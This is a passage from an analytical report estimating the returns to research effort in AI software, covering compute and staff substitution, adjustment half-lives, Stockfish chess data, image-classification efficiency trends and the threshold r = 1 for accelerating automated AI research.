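It is less clearly right for 2026, because AI systems now do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute that runs those systems as a third input with its own spending share. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running its own models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, so the initial effect on g_R was small. A 100-fold rise in six months is a growth rate of 9.2 a year, which adds only 0.09 to g_R at a spending share of 1 percent, but would add 0.92 and nearly double g_R at a share of 10 percent (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues leave the third input out of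 their own calculation because nobody outside the labs knows its share and their estimate of software progress dates from 2024.

### When the weight drifts

The index E^ε L^(1−ε), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas form, keeps ε constant whatever the ratio of the two inputs. When chips get cheaper, a lab therefore buys just enough extra compute to keep compute's share of its spending the same.

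A more general index allows the share to move. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form is

R = [γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is a fixed parameter between zero and one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising lab raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to Cobb–Douglas. When σ is below one, the inputs are poor substitutes, and compute's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper because the lab's extra purchases do not make up for the lower price. When σ is above one, the share rises.

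Compute's elasticity, which still equals its share of spending, now depends on the ratio of the inputs:

ε/(1−ε) = [γ/(1−γ)] (E/L)^ρ

The logarithm of the left side therefore changes at the rate ρ(g_E − g_L). With the OpenAI growth rates, g_E − g_L is 0.45 a year. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio of the two weights shrinks at a rate of 0.45 a year, from 2 to 1 in favour of compute to about 1 to 5 after five years. The table compares this with σ = 2, for which ρ is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

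| Years from the start | Compute's weight at σ = 0.5 | g_R | Compute's weight at σ = 2 | g_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.24 |

If the trends continued, g_R would eventually fall to the slower input's growth rate, 0.85, if researchers and compute are poor substitutes, and rise to the faster input's rate, 1.3, if they are good substitutes. The steady-rate formula assumes a constant ε, so it holds exactly only when σ = 1, when both inputs grow equally fast, or in the long-run limit. However, g_R changes slowly, falling by only a fifth after five years at σ = 0.5. The cumulative effect on research effort is larger, with a 174-fold rise instead of the 314-fold rise that a constant g_R would give.

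Substitution matters far more if one input stops growing. At σ = 0.5 and today's weights, unlimited researchers with today's compute could raise research effort by at most 50 percent, and unlimited compute with today's researchers could at most triple it (own arithmetic). Under Cobb–Douglas, neither input has such a ceiling.

Past budgets are evidence against σ = 0.5, at least if the relevant input is raw compute. The same arithmetic, run backwards from a compute weight of two thirds, implies that compute made up 95 percent of research spending five years earlier. Whitfill and Wu find the opposite trend, with the staff share falling as compute became cheaper.

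### What Whitfill and Wu estimated

Their method follows from the cost-minimising lab. In the CES case, the lab's best mix satisfies

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

so σ is the slope of a line relating compute per employee to the cost of an employee relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted that line to yearly figures for their four AI developers, allowing each company its own constant. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from company accounts where these existed and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. For p they used the rental price of whichever chips each company was probably using that year.

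The price trends explain why their two versions disagree. In the first version, compute became cheaper relative to staff and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which makes the two inputs look like good substitutes. The second version counts near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used in the company's own training runs. Training runs grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. The companies still spent a rising share on experiments, which makes experiments and researchers look like complements.

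| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The checks in the first column differ more from the main results than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the checks qualitatively similar. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from above one to 0.89, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above one. Both estimates are compatible with Cobb–Douglas.

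The second column is more stable, partly because Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute of one third. Using the wrong ratio would distort the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. If research compute were always nine times training compute, as Epoch's estimate for OpenAI suggests, only the constant would change.

They offer one reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training run size to the regression should not have changed the slope, but the slope changed completely. This is weak evidence, because adding a control can also make a bad model worse. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Short of randomised trials, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

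### Operations or experiments

The choice between measuring compute as raw compute or as near-frontier experiments affects the growth of research effort more than σ does. If research compute and the largest training runs grow at the same rate, a lab can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and only its staff grows. Even under Cobb–Douglas, where the weight on experiments is still two thirds because the spending is the same under either measure, g_R is one third of 0.85, or 0.28. This is a quarter of the 1.15 obtained from raw compute. If experiments and researchers are also poor substitutes, g_R falls over time from 0.28 towards zero (own arithmetic).

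This is the most serious challenge to the 1.15 figure, and it has some merit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That is a continuous growth rate of 1.4 to 1.6 per year, at least as fast as the growth in OpenAI's compute spending.

The extreme version is hard to believe because it leaves no room for researchers to get better at predicting large runs from small ones. The number of near-frontier experiments is also not always flat. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while the company's R&D compute spending nearly doubled, so for a while it could run more experiments at the scale of its newest model. The true growth rate of research effort is probably between the two measures, lower than 1.15 but much higher than 0.28.

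Experiment compute can also enter the equation in other ways, or not at all, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

### Whose research counts?

Some of the ideas in OpenAI's software come from outside the company. For example, language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and which researchers developed for image recognition. University groups also contribute ideas, and their staff and compute have probably grown much more slowly than those of the leading labs, so leaving them out overstates the growth in research effort.

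The size of this error depends on how large the outside contribution was at the start. Suppose that outsiders supplied half of all useful research effort in some year, and that their effort grew at 0.2 a year while the labs' grew at 1.15. Total effort would grow at 0.68 in that year. Two years later it would be growing at 1.03, because the labs would by then supply most of the effort (own arithmetic). On these numbers, a lab-only measure is badly wrong for the early years of the boom and nearly right later. It would stay wrong if universities supplied a kind of idea that labs could not replace with more effort of their own. Outside research could also matter less than its share of effort suggests, since methods from people without frontier-scale compute may not work at that scale.

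Denain and Wu note that ideas also pass between companies, through routes such as publications, rumours, training on a rival's outputs, and learning that something can be done. They reasoned that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and could put more of its R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, and they draw no firm conclusion from three companies. If such borrowing is common, a lab's software efficiency depends on the research effort of the whole industry. That effort grows at the same rate as one lab's if all labs grow at the same rate, and faster if new labs keep entering.

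## How fast progress settles at the steady rate

The steady-rate formula is exact only after a field has finished adjusting to the growth of its inputs. The estimate that research effort grows at 1.15 a year covers only the period since late 2022. The parallel-effort exponent λ is the main factor in whether those three years are long enough for AI software progress to reach its steady rate.

### The adjustment equation

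Multiplying the differentiated law of motion by g_A gives

dg_A/dt = g_A(λ g_R − β g_A)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population growing towards the number its habitat can support. Here the growth rate of software efficiency levels off at the steady rate g* = λ g_R/β.

The equation is easier to solve for u = 1/g_A:

du/dt = −(dg_A/dt)/g_A² = β − λ g_R u

This is linear, so u approaches its steady value, 1/g*, exponentially. If the growth rate at time zero is g_0, turning u back into g_A gives

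g_A(t) = g* / [1 + (g*/g_0 − 1) e^(−λ g_R t)]

The doubling time of A is u times ln 2, so the gap between the actual and the steady doubling time halves every

ln 2/(λ g_R)

years, however large the gap is. The growth rate itself follows this half-life only when it is already close to g*. A field that starts at a tenth of its steady rate has reached 18 percent of it after one half-life and 64 percent after four, while a field that starts at twice its steady rate is only a third above it after one (own arithmetic).

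The difficulty exponent β affects the steady value of g_A but not how quickly g_A approaches it. A higher β makes each gain slow later progress more, but it also lowers the steady rate, so gains arrive more slowly and the two effects cancel.

In the more complex model of *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, the steady path is stable against small disturbances under the baseline settings, but those settings do not meet the condition for convergence from every starting point.

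### Two cases

If research effort grows at 1.15 a year and r is 1, A doubles every 7.2 months at its steady rate. If the field starts at half that rate, its initial doubling time is 14.5 months.

If λ is 1, the half-life is ln 2/1.15, or 0.60 years (about 7 months). After three years the doubling time is 7.5 months, and progress has for practical purposes settled at its steady rate. If λ is 0.2, the half-life is ln 2/0.23, or 3.0 years. After three years the doubling time is still 10.9 months, and A is growing at two thirds of its steady rate (own arithmetic).

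The same formula gives how long the boost lasts in the earlier invented example, where doubling the staff overnight raised g_A from 0.90 to 1.07. With λ at 0.5, about half of that increase is gone after 18 months.

### Why AI adjusts faster than the wider economy

The table gives half-lives for several rates of input growth. The middle value of λ is the one Erdil and colleagues fitted to the chess engine Stockfish. The half-lives are this report's own calculations.

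| Research input | g_R (per year) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.39 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs, raw compute and staff | 1.15 | 7 months | 18 months | 3 years |
| AI labs, near-frontier experiments and staff | 0.28 | 2.5 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Stockfish | 0.23 | 3 years | 8 years | 15 years |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 0.05 | 13 years | 34 years | 67 years |
| A population growing at 1 percent | 0.01 | 69 years | 177 years | 347 years |

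The last row matters because a national research force cannot outgrow the population forever. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that biology limits how fast humans can reproduce. An economy whose research force grows only as fast as its population could need centuries to settle at the steady rate.

The share of the original gap that remains after t years, e^(−λ g_R t), equals (R_0/R_t)^λ, where R_0 and R_t are research effort at the start and at time t. For a given λ, this share depends only on how many times research effort has multiplied. At the 5.15 percent annual growth rate that Erdil and colleagues calculate for American research inputs, effort rose about 30-fold between 1948 and 2014. At a growth rate of 1.15 a year, AI labs multiply their effort 30-fold in three years (own arithmetic). If λ were the same in both, AI would close the same share of its gap in three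 years as the American economy did in 66.

This makes the steady state a better guide in AI, with two reservations. First, new disturbances may also arrive faster. If a major change of method comes with every tenfold increase in research effort, AI will spend as large a share of its time off the steady path as any other field. Second, research effort has to grow at a constant rate while g_A adjusts to it, and individual labs' compute spending has varied a good deal from year to year.

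A field can also settle at a rate that will not last. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* argues that American growth has been stable even though it depended on increases in schooling and in the share of people doing research, which cannot continue forever. Likewise, a constant g_A in AI would show that software progress has adjusted to the present growth of staff and compute, but not that this growth can continue.

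### Stockfish, a slow case

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved almost continuously for more than a decade. Epoch AI trusts its estimate for Stockfish more than its estimates for other kinds of software because few have such detailed records of both progress and effort.

Erdil and colleagues measured output using 255 measurements of playing strength in Elo points. They converted a gain of ΔE points into an efficiency multiple of exp(ΔE/143). The constant 143 agrees with the figure in *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, where a 1 percent speedup is worth 1.43 Elo points in games with about a minute per player.

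They measured input as the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, averaged over the previous 30 days. Fishtest is the project's testing system, where developers submit proposed changes and volunteers' computers play games between the changed program and the current one. The number of tests is closer to experiment compute than to researcher labour, and it does not account for how many games each test takes.

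These two series give the earlier estimates of r. Dividing the growth rates (55 percent a year by 23 percent) gives 2.4, and fitting the law of motion gives 0.83. For the fit, Erdil and colleagues used a version of the law that allows for random variation, including sudden upward jumps. They chose the parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed record most probable. They estimated a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.15 on r.

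Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests mattered at all. A model with λ fixed at zero fitted significantly worse than one with free λ (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the record, the model with free λ fitted the rest somewhat better, with a likelihood about 16 times higher (own arithmetic). They consider this weaker evidence than they would like.

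With λ at 0.39 and inputs growing at 0.23 a year, the gap between the doubling time and its steady value has a half-life of 7.7 years, so only about 60 percent of it would have closed over the decade or so of data. The fitted steady rate is 0.83 × 0.23, or 0.19 a year, about a third of the 0.55 that Stockfish averaged. A smooth path consistent with both that average and the fitted parameters would have to start at about 1.65 a year and fall to about 0.30 after ten years (own arithmetic). On this reading, dividing the growth rates gave too high an answer because most of the record comes from an early period of unusually fast progress.

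### Did Stockfish really slow down?

Elo figures for recent versions are consistent with that account. According to the release notes, Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16, and Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 over version 17. Version 16 came out in June 2023 and version 18 in January 2026, so the fixed conversion implies growth of about 0.25 a year (own arithmetic).

Direct comparisons of thinking time, by contrast, show recent efficiency growth no slower than the average for the whole earlier record. *Useful data* reports that version 14 needs about 16 times as long as version 17 to play equally well in games of a minute per player, and about 6 times as long in ten-second games. Those versions appeared in July 2021 and September 2024, so efficiency grew at between 0.56 and 0.87 a year (own arithmetic).

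The conversion from Elo probably causes the discrepancy. *Useful data* gives the figure of 1.43 points only for speedups below about 5 percent, but Erdil and colleagues had to apply it to a cumulative gain of more than a hundredfold. In one set of minute-long games, version 17 beat version 14 by 164 Elo points. The formula converts this to a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency, whereas the direct comparison gives a 16-fold gain.

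If the formula understated the logarithm of every gain in that proportion, the true r would be 2.4 times as high, or about 2.0. Rescaling the logarithm of A only rescales β, so the estimate of λ would not change and the half-life would still be nearly eight years (own arithmetic).

The understatement was probably larger for newer versions. In tournaments among successive versions, with two of the three sets of opening positions tested, a 20 percent time advantage was worth about 38 Elo points to version 7 but only about 25 to version 15. An Elo point therefore represents a larger efficiency gain in the newer versions. A fixed conversion from Elo to efficiency makes progress appear to slow more than it did, which raises the estimate of β and lowers that of r.

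So the Stockfish study is good evidence that dividing growth rates can give badly wrong results when adjustment is slow, but much weaker evidence that r for chess software is below 1.

### The jump in 2020

In August 2020, Stockfish began judging positions with a small neural network instead of rules handwritten by chess experts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 Elo points in test matches. On the fixed conversion, this change raised efficiency by a factor of 1.9, equal to 14 months of average progress (own arithmetic).

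Most of the work behind the idea does not appear in the Fishtest record. Programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, introduced the method, and contributors later brought it to Stockfish. Dividing growth rates attributes the whole gain to Stockfish's own tests. But leaving out those 90 points lowers the ratio only from 2.4 to about 2.1 (own arithmetic), so the jump explains little of the difference from 0.83.

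The years after the jump are harder to reconcile with the model. In the law of motion, a jump in A slows later growth. With β at 0.48, a 1.9-fold jump should have slowed it by about a quarter, but Stockfish improved faster instead. In the *Useful data* tournaments, it gained 135 points in the little over three years between versions 8 and 11, and 222 points in the less than two years between versions 12 and 15, or about three times as many points per year. With λ at 0.39, extra effort could have produced such an acceleration only if tests per day had risen more than 16-fold (own arithmetic).

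A better explanation is that the neural network opened up a new set of improvements, such as better training data and larger networks. In the model, this is a rise in θ, the constant for research productivity. The rise doesn't change the steady rate, but it lifts progress well above that rate, and the excess has a half-life of nearly eight years. Erdil and colleagues allowed for jumps in A but kept θ constant. AI has had changes of method at least as large as this one, so fitting AI data with a fixed θ could produce the same error.

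### Did effort drive progress, or the reverse?

Reverse causation, which Erdil and colleagues could not correct for, may have distorted the fitted λ. When the neural network arrived and easy gains were in sight, programmers had good reason to submit more changes and chess enthusiasts to lend more computers. If they did, the fit would treat progress that the new method made possible as an effect of the extra tests. The fitted λ would then be too high, and the true half-life would be longer than eight years.

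The estimate of λ could also be biased downward if volunteers work harder when progress stalls, because high effort would then coincide with slow improvement.

A correction would require the amount of testing to have changed for an unrelated reason, such as a company lending Fishtest thousands of spare processors after a building project fell through.

### When dividing growth rates is safe

The size of the error follows from adding up the differentiated law over the whole period:

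average g_A / average g_R = r × [1 − ln(g_T/g_0) / (λ ln(R_T/R_0))]

Here g_0 and g_T are the growth rates of A at the start and end, and R_0 and R_T are the levels of research effort at those times. The result is exact if the law holds without noise (own arithmetic).

If A grows equally fast at the start and end of the period, the logarithm of g_T/g_0 is zero and the ratio equals r, whatever λ is. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this case when they treat the ratio as approximately right for AI. The ratio overstates r if progress slowed over the period and understates it if progress accelerated. The error shrinks as λ or the total growth of effort increases. Erdil and colleagues prove that the ratio approaches r when inputs rise continuously and λ is large.

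The shortcut works for the American economy. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research inputs by 5.15 percent, a ratio of 0.27, which is close to the 0.25 from the full statistical fit. Research inputs grew about 30-fold, and the fitted λ was 1.33, though with a very wide margin of error. With those values, the ratio would be only 15 percent too high even if the growth rate had halved over the period. In Stockfish, where inputs grew about tenfold and λ was 0.39, the same halving would make the ratio 77 percent too high (own arithmetic).

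If software progress at AI labs became 20 percent faster over three years in which research effort grew at 1.15 a year, the ratio would be 5 percent below r with λ = 1 and 26 percent below with λ = 0.2 (own arithmetic). Either error is smaller than the uncertainty about the growth of research effort. If g_A changed by a factor of two or more, the error would no longer be smaller than that uncertainty, at least if λ is low.

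Checking that g_A was steady requires measurements from several dates, but many fields have only one average. Erdil and colleagues had one growth rate, over about two decades, for SAT solvers (programs that solve logic problems) and another for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints). Dividing growth rates gave an r of 4.2 for SAT solvers and 1.5 for linear programming. A Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the parameters, gave medians of 3.5 and 1.1. One average cannot show whether progress was slowing, so the Bayesian method relies on its assumptions for that, and its lower figures are not necessarily better.

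## Testing the prediction on computer vision

Image classification has two published measurements of software progress, with doubling times of about 16 months and about 9 months. Erdil and colleagues divided the faster rate by the growth in the number of researchers and got an r of about 1.45. The slower rate would have given about 0.8.

The difference matters because r = 1 is a threshold in the debate about AI systems that do their own research. Epoch AI explains that if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research needed only thinking, progress would speed up without limit if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

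### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, most of them open-source re-implementations that they trained with little tuning. Only five of the 15 set a new record for the least compute needed to match AlexNet, and these define the trend. Efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a growth rate of 0.52 a year.

The paper gives no confidence interval, but some of its checks show how much the result depends on training details. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the doubling time about 17 months (own arithmetic). Changing how the training step size shrinks over time often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. A factor of four over seven years changes the annual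 growth rate by 0.20, which is large compared with the estimated rate of 0.52.

A higher target made little difference. Efficiency at reaching ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9 percent on the top-five measure, doubled every 17 months.

The record-setting networks also give a rough idea of whether progress was steady. Efficiency grew at about 0.73 a year from AlexNet to GoogLeNet in 2014, 0.53 from GoogLeNet to the first ShuffleNet in 2017, and 0.37 from ShuffleNet to EfficientNet in 2019 (own arithmetic, from publication years). That looks like a slowdown, but each rate depends on just two networks, and one more good design in 2018 could have changed that pattern.

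### Fitting a model to many networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining old networks. They extended an existing dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet and estimated each model's training compute, mainly from its design and how long it was trained. They took at most three models from any paper and left out re-implementations and networks designed by automated search. Excluding automated search would rule out EfficientNet, the end point of the 16-month trend.

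Their statistical model treats accuracy P (the share of images for which the first guess is right) as the product of a compute term and a data term:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year (year − 2012) + α_compute ln(compute)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. The model also includes random noise.

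The year and ln(compute) affect C only through a weighted sum, so a later date can make up for less compute. The fitted coefficients are 0.159 for the year and 0.154 for ln(compute). One year of progress therefore has the same effect on C as raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which is equivalent to doubling compute every 8.1 months (own arithmetic).

Erdil and Besiroglu measured the uncertainty by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data. The mean doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. The interval is wide partly because very different parameter values can fit this dataset almost equally well.

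They also assumed a constant rate of improvement, because most of their models came from the later years and there were too few to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn against reading the result as evidence that progress was constant.

### Why the measurements differ

The two results are statistically compatible, so some or all of the gap could be chance. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) note in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the same work, that 16 months lies well inside their interval.

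Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless offer two explanations. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target to show what newer networks do best. For example, VGG-11, a 2014 network, reached a final top-five accuracy of 86.8 percent in Hernandez and Brown's tests, compared with AlexNet's 79.0 percent. But it needed 38 percent more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's level (own arithmetic), so it counts as a step backwards on the fixed-accuracy measure.

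The measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the accuracy target. In the fitted model, the compute needed for 60 percent first-guess accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halves every 0.67 months. These rates differ because the data term caps accuracy. According to the fitted coefficients, a 2012 network trained on as many images as AlexNet could not have exceeded about 86 percent with any amount of compute (own arithmetic). Near such a cap, slightly better use of data greatly reduces the compute needed, so the measured rate is no longer very informative.

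But an easy target does not explain the gap between 9 and 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's first-guess accuracy at around 63 percent, and near that level their model still gives a halving time of under 8 months. The 17-month doubling time at ResNet-50's accuracy also counts against this explanation.

Their other explanation is that re-implementations run on modern software libraries, which helps the old networks and hides some progress. This is also doubtful, because better libraries mostly make a chip perform operations faster, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than time. Libraries could instead have biased the 9-month figure. Where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred compute from chip-hours, they often assumed that chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed. If chips in newer projects ran faster than that, those projects used more compute than estimated, and their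 networks look more efficient than they were.

Differences in training probably matter more. Hernandez and Brown believe the re-implemented AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original, which shrinks the measured gain. They also expect that tuning the newer networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly would have increased the gain. Both points suggest that progress was faster than the 16-month figure implies. The 9-month figure includes improvements in training methods, because it uses each network as its inventors trained it.

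The 16-month figure follows the definition of software efficiency more closely, but the 9-month figure draws on far more networks, so neither is clearly the better measure of A.

### Counting authors

Erdil and colleagues measured the research input by counting unique authors in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. They included only papers that OpenAlex had tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning" (the use of neural networks with many layers).

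The estimated r of 1.45 and the 9-month doubling time imply that the number of authors grew at a continuous rate of about 0.64 a year, or 1.9-fold annually. At that rate, it would have grown almost 600-fold between 2012 and 2022 (own arithmetic).

Research effort on image classification probably didn't grow that much. Deep learning was a small part of computer vision in 2012, and many of the later authors must have been vision researchers who switched methods. They brought skills and ideas with them, and some of their earlier work was probably useful to the field before they were counted as part of it. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that a narrow count of a new field can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

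The count also gives equal weight to a student with one paper on medical scans and a full-time designer of better networks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the vision estimate to argue that r is probably above one today, and adds that the quality of the average researcher may have changed.

A broader measure of research input can give a very different r. Hernandez and Brown cite figures for private investment in AI start-ups, which rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, a growth rate of 0.29 a year. Dividing 0.52 by 0.29 gives an r of 1.8, more than twice the value from the author count for the same efficiency trend (own arithmetic). Start-up investment is a poor measure of vision research, since it pays for salespeople and offices in every branch of AI. But the calculation shows that a broader input could raise r as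 easily as the slower efficiency trend lowers it.

### The ratio with each efficiency measure

The table shows several measurements of efficiency growth, each divided by the implied growth in authors, 0.64 a year. The growth rates and all the ratios except 1.45 were calculated for this report.

| Efficiency measure | Doubling time | g_A (per year) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 0.52 | 0.8 |
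| Training to ResNet-50's accuracy, 2015–2019 | 17 months | 0.49 | 0.8 |
| Fitted model, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| Fitted model, fast end of the interval | 3.55 months | 2.34 | 3.7 |
| Fitted model, slow end of the interval | 25.4 months | 0.33 | 0.5 |

With this author count, r equals one at a doubling time of 13 months. The two main measurements fall on either side of 13 months, and the fitted model's interval extends well above and below it.

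The periods in the first two rows do not match, because the 0.64 is an average for 2012 to 2022. The number of deep-learning authors probably grew fastest in the early years, when the field was tiny. If it grew at 0.8 a year up to 2019 (an illustrative figure), the 16-month doubling time would imply an r of 0.65.

If authors are the right input, vision should have adjusted quickly enough that dividing growth rates is a fairly safe way to estimate r. With the number of authors growing at 0.64 a year, the gap between the actual and steady doubling times halves every 13 months if λ = 1, and every 2.8 years if λ = 0.39, the value fitted to Stockfish. If the slowdown in the AlexNet record was real and the growth rate roughly halved, the ratio of 0.8 is somewhat too high, and the true r would be about 0.7 with λ = 1 and 0.6 with λ = 0.39 (own arithmetic).

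The threshold of one also applies to the efficiency of running AI systems, because this efficiency determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. Epoch AI points out that its vision data are about training and so do not quite fit the argument. Hernandez and Brown briefly checked the compute needed to run vision models. They found that the compute needed to classify an image halved every 15 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 13 months at ResNet-50's. With the same author count, those rates give an r of 0.9 and 1.0 respectively (own arithmetic).

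### What one data point can add

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for vision using a Bayesian method. The median is 1.44, with a 90 percent interval from 0.82 to 2.42, and more than three quarters of the probability lies above one.

They started with broad assumptions about λ and β, under which r had a median of one and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. They then updated on a single observation of output, the 9-month doubling time, which narrowed the interval for r from a factor of about 1,400 to a factor of three.

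Most of that precision comes from another assumption. The calculation needs a prior for how fast the field was improving at the start, and Erdil and colleagues centred it on the rate that steady growth would imply. They acknowledge that this choice considerably affects the results. It makes steady growth in both inputs and efficiency the typical case before any data are used, and in steady growth r equals the ratio of the growth rates. The median of 1.44 is therefore not independent support for the ratio of 1.45.

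The interval for r is also too narrow, because the calculation treats the 9-month doubling time as exact. Uncertainty in the doubling time alone allows an r from 0.5 to 3.7, even if the author count is exact.

The individual exponents remain almost unknown, with 90 percent intervals of 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and 0.22 to 4.05 for β. A single observation also cannot show whether the growth model is right, because for any positive growth in efficiency and inputs, some value of r fits exactly.

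The record does allow us to repeat Jones's test of Romer's original assumption. At a growth rate of 0.64 a year, the number of authors would have grown about 86-fold between 2012 and 2019. On Romer's assumption, the growth rate of efficiency should also have risen 86-fold (own arithmetic), but it stayed about the same or fell. Even if research effort grew much more slowly than this, the result is strong evidence that either ideas got harder to find or extra researchers added little, though it doesn't show which.

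### Adding experiment compute

An author count leaves out experiment compute. If experiment compute grew faster than the number of authors, the true r is lower than an estimate based on authors alone.

No series for vision experiment compute has turned up, so any correction has to be illustrative. Suppose that experiment compute grew fourfold a year, a rate of 1.39, and that compute and labour had equal weights in research effort (ε = 0.5). Then

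g_R = (0.5 × 1.39) + (0.5 × 0.64) = 1.01

and the 9-month doubling time gives an r of 0.92/1.01, or about 0.9. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of compute growth (own arithmetic).

| Growth of experiment compute | g_R (per year) | r, 9-month doubling | r, 16-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 0.52 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.9× a year (same as authors) | 0.64 | 1.45 | 0.8 |
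| 3× a year | 0.87 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4× a year | 1.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6× a year | 1.21 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With equal weights on researchers and compute, and with the faster efficiency measure, r falls below one once experiment compute grows more than about 3.4-fold a year. That rate is plausible for a period in which researchers moved from a few gaming chips to large clusters, but nobody has shown that typical vision groups increased their compute that quickly. The compute weight may also have been below 0.5, because universities did much of this research and probably spent a smaller share of their budgets on computing than today's AI companies do.

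Counting compute also changes the meaning of r, which then describes the effect of doubling both researchers and compute. With r at 0.9 and ε at 0.5, doubling the researchers alone would eventually raise efficiency by only 0.45 of a doubling, or 37 percent. If the author-only ratio of 1.45 were right, doubling the researchers would raise efficiency 2.7-fold (own arithmetic).

Forethought estimates that r for AI software as a whole is roughly 1 to 4, after adding improvements not counted in training efficiency. It lowers that range to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed, partly because growing compute may have let researchers find methods that work only at a larger scale, although better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

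Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a miniature vision transformer with only as much compute as a network from 1989. Many of the best recent image classifiers are vision transformers, but this one performed poorly, so researchers limited to 1989 levels of compute would have had little reason to pursue the design. However, Karpathy more than halved the 1989 network's error rate by adding other modern techniques, with no extra compute or data, so many of the later ideas did not depend on scale.

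### Has newer work updated the record?

Publications from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the two old measurements. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the 44-fold gain and the 16-month doubling time. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) both use the 9-month estimate. New measurements have mostly been of language models, as in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

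Estimates of r have changed a little more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists two from 2025 that use vision data: Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 (range 0.73 to 2.09) and Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6). Both central values are below 1.45, and both ranges include 1.

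## Testing the prediction on language models

Language models allow a better test than image classifiers because figures exist for both the staff and the compute behind them. The estimate that research effort grows at about 1.15 a year comes from OpenAI, which builds such models. Dividing the growth rate of language models' software efficiency by 1.15 gives r. But published measurements of that growth range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers have measured different things.

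### The historical baseline

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Developers first train a model on a large body of text to lower this loss, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools.

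The standard estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), covers pre-training only. They collected test results for more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured loss on three standard text datasets, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. For their main analysis, they kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

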